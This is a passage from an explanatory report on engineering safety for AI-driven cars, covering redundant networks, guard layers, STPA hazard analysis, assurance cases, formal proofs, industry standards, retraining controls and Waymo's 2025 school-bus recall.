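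*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. The 69 attempts covered five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 passed the first 200 tests. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent did not eliminate these shared failures.

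Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Judging by the failure counts, 18 of the 48 programs appear to have failed on the same 419 inputs for this reason.

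Voting still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three programs, the average fell from 387 to 131 failures per million. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program that failed 10,469 times per million. Without that program, the average before voting would have been 173. Almost a third of the groups still failed, nearly all because two or three members shared the geometry mistake. Better models are now available and may avoid this mistake, but they would still share any error that comes from the specification.

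### Networks trained separately

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) looked for the same effect in networks that detect objects in simulated street scenes. YOLOv8n alone made errors on about 19 percent of objects, counting missed objects and false detections. When they added four networks of other designs, all five made the same error in 4.4 percent of cases. So for most of the objects YOLOv8n got wrong, at least one other network was right.

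The errors were far from independent, however. YOLOv8n and a second network, RT-DETR, were both wrong in 9.6 percent of cases, compared with the at most 3.4 percent expected from the paper's figures if their errors were independent. Similar networks tended to share more errors. YOLOv8n and its older relative YOLOv5n, for example, were both wrong in 15.6 percent of cases. But the pair with the most shared errors, at 15.8 percent, was YOLOv5n and SSD, which are not closely related.

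The car must also determine which network is right. Nagao and Machida compared voting rules using mean average precision, a score between 0 and 1 that reflects both missed objects and false detections. The best single network scored 0.588, higher than a majority vote of all five (0.559) or a vote that required all five to agree (0.410). A vote of four networks that required at least two to agree scored 0.609, so adding a network can make the result worse.

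### Layers of protection

An extra layer can make the last guard intervene less often, even if it isn't independent of the other layers. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as their model. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. Only the shutdown system has to support the full safety claim. The limitation system prevents most shutdowns, which are expensive.

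A car could have a similar middle layer. Suppose the main network detects a cardboard box on the road and plans to drive over it. A simple emergency guard would detect an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A second learned system that treats every object as solid could change lanes well before that. If the emergency guard would otherwise intervene once in 1,000 hours and the middle layer handles 90 percent of those situations, the guard intervenes once in 10,000 hours.

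A safe manoeuvre can still trigger the emergency guard, so the main planner must account for the conditions that trigger the guard and sometimes take a slower route around an obstacle.

### False alarms and unsafe stops

A guard that brakes needlessly can cause crashes. In a hypothetical fleet of a million cars, each car drives 300 hours a year and faces one emergency per 1,000 hours. The cars' networks fail in 2 percent of the fleet's 300,000 emergencies, or 6,000 a year. A guard that catches 90 percent of these failures prevents 5,400 crashes a year. If it also brakes needlessly once per 1,000 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops leads to a crash, it causes 300 crashes a year.

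On these assumptions, the guard would do more good than harm even with a false stop every 60 hours. But drivers would probably switch it off even if false stops were much rarer than that. A driverless car has nobody to switch it off, but its passengers and the people behind it would not tolerate such stops either.

Stopping can also be unsafe, for instance on a freeway, in a tunnel or on a railway crossing. Bloomfield and Rushby note that San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews. The fallback controller could slow down and continue to the next exit or lay-by, but it would have to steer, follow the lane and watch for traffic, which requires much of the perception that the guard was meant to do without.

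### Added complexity

A guard of 10,000 lines with 0.5 defects per thousand lines contains about five defects. The guard also needs control of the brakes, so a single fault in it can stop the car. Two protective systems can also conflict, as in the Uber test car, whose developers switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

*Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) warns that AI functions and the rest of a machine can interfere with each other through shared resources. A neural network may need more processing time in a crowded scene than in an empty one. If the guard runs on the same processor, it may respond late when many people are near the car. Giving the guard its own processor, power supply and sensor avoids this, but adds cost and more parts that can break.

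### Human takeover

Some designs use a person as the fallback controller. Hugues and Cancila argue that humans cannot correct problems in fast-acting systems with poorly defined safety mechanisms. They give no measurements, but simple arithmetic supports their claim for emergencies. If a driver needs 3 seconds to look up, understand the scene and press the brake, the example car travels 60 metres before braking starts. If a person steps out 30 metres ahead, the car reaches them in 1.5 seconds.

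Better automation makes the driver a less reliable fallback in one respect, because takeovers become rarer. If a car needs its driver once in 1,000 hours, someone who drives 300 hours a year will have to take over about once every three years. Between takeovers the driver gets no practice and, like the Uber operator, may stop watching the road.

Driver takeover is more realistic when the car can give notice. If a map shows that the operating domain ends in 500 metres, the driver has 25 seconds at 20 metres per second. The car still needs a fallback for drivers who don't respond, such as slowing down and stopping at a suitable place before the domain ends.

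## Safety arguments, standards and control of changes

Tests, guards and redundancy each supply evidence for part of a safety claim. Engineers still have to show that the combined evidence supports the whole claim and that they haven't overlooked a danger. They therefore start from the harm the car could do and work back to its possible causes.

### Hazard analysis with STPA

Traditional hazard analysis looks for parts that might break, so it largely misses hazards such as a car misjudging a child at the kerb when nothing in the car is broken. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. In this view, an accident happens when the people and computers in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides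 the analysis into four steps.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss under the worst conditions. "The camera fails" does not qualify, since it is only one possible cause. The example car has at least two hazards:

- H1: The car is too close to a person in its path to stop in time.
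- H2: The car brakes hard on a clear road with traffic close behind.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. The braking software commands the brakes and receives data about the road from the camera and the speed sensor. The driver can also brake, accelerate or switch the system off. Above both, the developers control the software through updates and use fleet data to see how well it works. An arrow shows only that a command can be sent, and the analysts do not assume that it is carried out.

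In the third step they ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas say that four categories cover every possibility.

| How the brake command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software doesn't give it | No braking when a person steps into the car's path |
| The software gives it in the wrong situation | Full braking on a clear motorway |
| The software gives it too early or too late | Braking starts half a second after a person steps out 30 metres ahead |
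| The software stops it too soon or continues it too long | The brakes release when a post briefly hides the person |

The categories may be complete, but analysts have to imagine the situations in the right-hand column. STPA is also a worst-case method, so analysts keep an unsafe command on the list even if it is unlikely or a safeguard exists. The list therefore doesn't show which dangers are common.

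The last step is to explain what could cause each unsafe command. A frequent reason is that the controller's model of the world is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft that vibrated as it unfolded its legs for landing. The vibration set off the touchdown signal, so the computer registered a landing and disabled the thrusters in mid-air. In the example car, a software defect, a flipped bit, a brittle network or missing context can each produce a wrong model of the road. Analysts also look for correct commands that have no effect, for instance because the brake pads are worn.

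A learned component may fail because of work done long before the car was on the road. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 studies that applied STPA to such systems. According to their table, only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Studying operation alone can show that a car misses half-hidden people, but not that annotators left such people unmarked. Qi and colleagues therefore add control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment. An analyst can then treat the instructions to annotators as a command and ask what happens if nobody gives them.

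They also propose analysing the network layer by layer, which is less convincing because nobody can say what an inner layer should produce. In their comparison on an emergency braking system, they mainly look at how many more control actions the extended method can model. This measures thoroughness but doesn't show whether engineers who use the method prevent more accidents.

### From a hazard to the training data

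To draw a bounding box correctly, an annotator needs more specific guidance than the hazard that the car might miss a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues linked the hazard to annotation for SMIRK, their simulated braking system, by deriving requirements at three levels.

| Level | Some of SMIRK's requirements |
|---|---|
| System | Brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Network | Miss at most 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 metres |
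| Network | In 99 percent of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian in at most one image |
| Network | Place each pedestrian within 50 centimetres of their true position |
| Data | Show people at 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, standing still or running at up to 15 km/h |
| Data | Include people who are partly hidden |
| Data | Draw boxes that contain the whole person and are at most 10 percent too large in any dimension |

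The numbers have to fit the car they are for. SMIRK gets the time to collision from a radar, but the example car judges distance from the bottom edge of the box. To keep the distance error within 50 centimetres for a person 30 metres away, the bottom edge must be correct to

1,000 × 1.3 ÷ 29.5 − 1,000 × 1.3 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.7 pixels

A person 1.7 metres tall is 57 pixels high at that distance, so a box that is 10 percent too tall can extend almost 6 pixels below the feet. The person would then seem to be 26 metres away, so the example car needs a much stricter rule for the bottom edge of a box than for the other three edges.

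SMIRK's requirements are also too weak for a car on public roads. They allow one sequence in 100 to contain two or more misses in five images. If every such sequence led to a collision, the car would fail in 1 percent of emergencies, 100 times the one in 10,000 that the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows. Most would not lead to a collision, because SMIRK processes ten images a second, so a car moving at 20 metres per second travels only 2 metres for each missed image, and the example car has 5 metres to spare. Three misses in a row would exceed that margin. The requirements also cover only upright people, so a network could meet all of them and still fail to detect someone lying in the road.

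Borg and colleagues rated needless braking as barely controllable, and that judgement is sound. They rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake, but this holds only if the driver has time. A distracted driver has too little time to brake when someone steps out 30 metres ahead.

The data requirements also shaped the tests. The developers trained the detector on three simulated characters and kept three others, including a child and a road worker, for the final test. This prevents the network from passing by recognising characters it had seen in training, but three new characters are a small sample of the variety among real people.

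### An assurance case for the missed pedestrian

An assurance case links such requirements to the evidence that the car meets them. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is a trustworthy fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Smaller claims support larger ones, forming a tree.

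Under many safety standards, engineers look up the integrity level that matches the risk and apply the methods listed for it. Adler and Klaes (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that this approach suits AI badly because nobody has shown which methods are enough for which level. At the highest level, a safety function should fail at most once in 10,000 demands, whereas trained models commonly misclassify between one input in ten and one in 1,000. With an assurance case, engineers must instead explain why their chosen measures are sufficient for their own system.

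Suppose the top claim is that the example car fails to brake in time in at most 100 of every million emergencies within its operational design domain. The engineers divide this allowance among the four sources of failure and their combinations.

| Subclaim (failures per million emergencies) | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Software defects cause at most 10 | Code reviews, static analysis, a proof for the code that commands the brakes, tests on the car's own computer | The written requirements are right |
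| Bit flips cause at most 1 | An upset rate of 1,000 FIT and a reload of the weights before every one-hour trip | Memory in production cars behaves like the memory in the beam test |
| Brittleness causes at most 60 | A radar guard stopped the car in all 1,000 test scenes where the network missed the person | These scenes resemble the network's misses on the road |
| Missing context causes at most 20 | Scenario tests with playing children, roadworks and police officers | The scenarios cover what happens in the domain |
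| Combinations cause at most 9 | Faults injected into the complete car, in easy and hard scenes | The engineers injected the combinations that matter |

The bit-flip subclaim is the easiest to support. Even if every flipped bit present in an emergency were fatal, these figures would give only 0.5 failures per million. The brittleness subclaim is harder to support, because a network that misses the person in 2 percent of emergencies fails 20,000 times in a million, and the guard may let only 60 of these failures through, or 0.3 percent. If the guard catches a thousand such failures in testing without missing one, that is just enough to support the 0.3 percent limit with 95 percent confidence. The evidence about combinations is the weakest, since nobody knows which ones the engineers left out.

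The safety case could fail if the people in the 1,000 test scenes were all adults, because children are smaller and may reflect less of the radar signal. If a tenth of emergencies involve children, the network misses about 2,000 children in a million emergencies. A guard that fails to detect 5 percent of these children adds 100 failures, which uses up the entire allowance. The engineers would have to test the radar with child-sized targets and, if it did badly, improve it or withdraw the claim.

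The argument can also fail if its subclaims are all true but don't cover every cause of a hazard. The STPA analysis listed worn brake pads as a cause of H1, but none of the five subclaims covers them. The engineers need to add a subclaim or narrow the top claim to when the car commands braking.

Suppliers provide much of the evidence, and they have to pass on the assumptions behind it. Adler and Klaes give the example of an infrared camera that can detect workers only if their body heat shows through their clothes. The buyer may have to restrict what people wear near the machine. Zheng and colleagues propose writing such conditions as contracts between components, which state what a component assumes about its inputs and what its outputs should satisfy if those assumptions hold. For a neural network, the property that the outputs should satisfy may be probabilistic.

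### Confirmation bias and structured challenge

People who write an assurance case want to reach its conclusion. Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support and overlook contrary evidence. In one example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because those involved assumed that an aircraft type that had flown for 30 years was "safe anyway".

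Bloomfield and Rushby answer this criticism with a stricter kind of assurance case, which they call Assurance 2.0. Its arguments must rest on established theories, and reviewers must argue against it. A reviewer attaches a specific doubt, such as the one about children and radar, to the claim it threatens, and the doubt stays there until the developers refute it or change the car. The aim is an indefeasible case, meaning that no remaining credible doubt would overturn the conclusion.

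SMIRK shows on a small scale that a formal inspection can reveal missing requirements. Borg and colleagues had each reviewer read the requirements document from an assigned perspective. The inspection led to two new requirements, that the network must detect pedestrians regardless of size and regardless of appearance. However, the reviewers all came from organisations that took part in the project, and a carmaker's own staff might hesitate to delay a launch.

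Structured challenge is a good answer to the criticism that an assurance case only collects supporting evidence, but reviewers can still overlook problems or have no reason to press unwelcome points. Leveson instead proposes looking for ways in which the system is unsafe. The two approaches combine well, because each scenario from STPA can be treated as a doubt to resolve in the assurance case. The choice of reviewers and their power to delay a release probably matter more than the notation.

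### Proofs against a model of the world

Some researchers want to replace much of this judgement with mathematics. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

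The case for proof is strongest for situations that testing is unlikely to reach, because a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that would take centuries to occur. Developers must also write down assumptions that an ordinary test report leaves unstated. People can rely on the proof without understanding the network's weights.

The difficulty lies in the model. The real risk is limited only by a sum:

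chance of harm ≤ limit proved in the model + chance that the world departs from the model

Suppose a proof shows that the example car has a negligible chance of failure in every emergency the model describes. To claim that the car fails in fewer than one in a million emergencies overall, engineers must also show that fewer than one in a million real emergencies depart from the model. Showing this by observation with 95 percent confidence takes about 3 million real emergencies. At one emergency per 1,000 hours, that is 3 billion hours of driving, the same amount needed to test the car directly against the aviation target.

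Supporters can reply that a model need not be accurate if it is cautious. It could allow every pedestrian to run in any direction at 4 metres per second, which would cover nearly everything real people do. But someone standing 2 metres from the car's path could then be in front of it within half a second. To rule out a collision, the car must always be able either to stop before it reaches the person or to get past within that time. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 8 metres per second squared, this requires

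0.2 × v + v² ÷ 16 ≤ 0.5 × v

so v can be at most 4.8 metres per second, or 11 mph, even ignoring the length of the car. A car that passed everyone on the pavement at that speed would be safe, but few people would buy it.

Zheng and colleagues also point out that sensor noise, blind spots and unfamiliar scenes affect any model that a machine builds of its surroundings, so the proof does not protect a person the car has failed to detect. Bloomfield and Rushby call the Guaranteed Safe AI proposals "speculative", which is fair for cars in mixed traffic. Such proofs are realistic and worthwhile for an aircraft inside a geofence, because engineers can describe its surroundings with a few equations.

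### What the standards require

None of the main standards for cars and aircraft was written to address this whole problem. The table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Document | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Control hazards from malfunctioning electronics and software | 2018 edition in use, third edition in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Find and reduce hazards from cars that work as designed but not well enough | Published in 2022 |
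| ISO/PAS 8800 | Set safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, manage its data and gather evidence | Published in December 2024 |
| UL 4600 | Write a safety case for a product that operates without human supervision | Third edition published in 2023 |
| DO-178C | Trace aircraft software to its requirements and test it | Published in 2011, still in use |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Develop and assure machine learning for aircraft | Draft |

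ISO 26262 sorts hazards into four automotive safety integrity levels, from A, the lowest, to D (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, 2026). The level depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it, and higher levels call for stricter methods. In *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262*, the certification company UL expects the third edition to extend the software part to machine learning, add guidance on training data and appear no earlier than 2027. That date seems realistic, since ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7* was still a working draft in 2026.

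ISO 21448 sets out an iterative process in which developers look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun, change the design where the risk is too high, and test the known dangerous scenarios. They then search for unknown dangerous scenarios and estimate how many remain. The standard covers foreseeable misuse by drivers but excludes deliberate attacks, such as stickers put on a stop sign to mislead a vehicle.

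ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, is the closest fit for the example car. According to ISO's summary, it covers requirements, data quality, architecture, testing and the evidence for an assurance argument. But it deals with machine learning in general, without details specific to deep neural networks. It is also a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue with less agreement than a full standard needs. Work on a series is at an early stage. In February, ISO (2026) listed a new part on definitions, and in March it received a proposal for one on general requirements. Work on a report about applying the specification to real cars began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*.

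UL 4600 calls for the most complete safety argument, but it addresses products without a human supervisor, so it does not directly cover a car whose driver is still in charge. Developers can choose their own methods, and the standard sets no acceptable accident rate.

Aviation has the strictest software standard, DO-178C, and the clearest mismatch between a standard and neural networks. DO-178C expects engineers to trace each requirement to code and to show that their tests have run all of that code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the second check is almost worthless for a neural network, because every input exercises all the units to some degree and a single test can therefore reach 100 percent coverage.

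In Europe, EASA wrote guidance first, while the FAA in the United States prefers to learn from individual projects. For now, EASA will not accept machine learning at the two highest of aviation's assurance levels, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. The FAA agreed with Collins Aerospace on how to certify a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes. This function is at the second-lowest level because the pilot can ignore the advice. Both authorities want networks to stop learning before they enter service. The FAA's approach produces experience sooner, but regulators can learn little from a network that recommends altitudes about one that lands an aircraft.

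The joint standard that should settle the method is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* now gives a target of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due to follow in mid-2027.

None of the published documents sets a limit on how many pedestrians a network may miss. They also treat malfunction and insufficient performance separately, so it is unclear which one covers a combination of the two. For example, a bit flip that matters only at dusk is a malfunction under ISO 26262, but it becomes dangerous because the network is weak, which falls under ISO 21448. A carmaker could have one team follow each standard correctly, yet never test the bit flip and the network's weakness together.

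The standards also differ in legal force. Aviation authorities approve a design before it carries passengers. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal rules that don't require ISO 26262 or the other voluntary standards, and the regulator often acts only after something has gone wrong.

### Retraining and the evidence for earlier versions

An assurance case describes one version of a car. Retraining changes all the weights in its neural network, so even a small addition to the training data can undo behaviour that earlier tests confirmed. Lee and colleagues add that developers who build on another company's model may not control its updates or even hear about them.

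To control changes, the developers first need records of which data, labels, settings and program produced each version. Otherwise they can't tell what has changed. They then do an impact analysis, going through the assurance case to find the evidence that no longer applies. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's guidance requires this analysis even when only the computer that runs the network changes. In the example case, the proof about brake commands still holds after the network is replaced, but the evidence from the 1,000 scenes in which the guard made up for the old network's misses doesn't, because the new network will miss different people.

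Regression tests repeat earlier tests on the new version. When developers test an old and a new network on the same 10,000 people, for example, they should compare the results for each person as well as the totals.

| | New network finds the person | New network misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| Old network finds the person | 9,750 | 50 |
| Old network misses the person | 130 | 70 |

The miss rate drops from 2 to 1.2 percent, but the new network misses 50 people whom the old one found. If 30 of them are among the 100 wheelchair users in the test set, the update has made the car far more dangerous for that group. Developers can prevent this by setting separate miss-rate limits for such groups. They also need fresh test images from time to time, because a team that keeps choosing the version with the best score on the same images will gradually select networks that happen to suit those images.

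After release, safety performance indicators show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should keep one metre away from pedestrians. Coming closer usually hurts nobody, but frequent violations by one car suggest a dirty or faulty sensor, and frequent violations across the fleet suggest a problem with the design or its safety case. UL 4600 has extensive requirements for such indicators.

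Indicators are useful because they respond much faster than accident counts. Suppose the fleet normally breaks the one-metre rule once in 1,000 hours, and the developers first install an update in 1,000 cars. If these cars drive 10 hours each, about 10 violations are normal. The probability of seeing 25 or more by chance is about 1 in 20,000, so if that happened, the developers would know within days that the update had made matters worse. With a fatal failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the expected number of deaths in the same 10,000 hours would be 0.001, and the developers could not detect a tenfold increase.

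Developers should keep the previous version ready to reinstall so that they can act on a bad result. Most airlines returned to earlier software after the A320 event. The evidence for that earlier version applies again only if the maps, cameras and other programs still match it. Reinstalling it also brings back any fault the update was meant to repair. If neither version is safe enough, the only quick remedy is to stop driving where the fault matters.

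### Waymo's school-bus recall

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In 2025 Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly failed to do so. The company updated the software across its fleet in November and recalled 3,067 cars in December, naming that update as the remedy. The violations continued, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

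Wilson writes that the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 violations after the update, although that may be the total for the school year, including violations before the update. Either way, the repair was incomplete. NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy works, which was still open in November 2026. The query could lead to another recall or to limits on where the cars drive.

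In one case the cause was a remote worker's mistake, not the software. The worker, in Michigan, misidentified a school bus, and the car broke the law as a result. Regression tests of the driving software alone would have missed this, because the control structure also includes the people who answer questions sent from the car. A test of the complete service would have to include the remote worker, the picture on their screen and the wording of the question.

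Waymo says it has received no citations for passing school buses since March 2026. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it, and schools close for much of the summer. A better indicator is the number of violations per stopped bus encountered. For example, if the fleet encountered 1,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passed one in 500 before the update, it would commit two violations a week. Two weeks without a violation would be good evidence of improvement, while one violation in the first few days would not prove that the update had failed. Waymo has the logs to calculate this rate, but the published figures include only the violations.

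Local officials asked the company to keep its cars away from schools while children were arriving and leaving, and it declined. This was a missed opportunity, because the old software wasn't safe either and a temporary restriction was the closest substitute for rolling back the update. The restriction would have suspended service only near known addresses, for a few hours a day.

Waymo argues that recall procedures do not suit software that a company improves continuously. The argument has some merit because Waymo can repair a whole fleet in days, while in a conventional recall owners must take their cars to a garage. NHTSA maintains that a remedy must demonstrably remove the risk. Fast updates make this requirement easier to meet, provided the company measures the violation rate before and after each update and publishes both figures.
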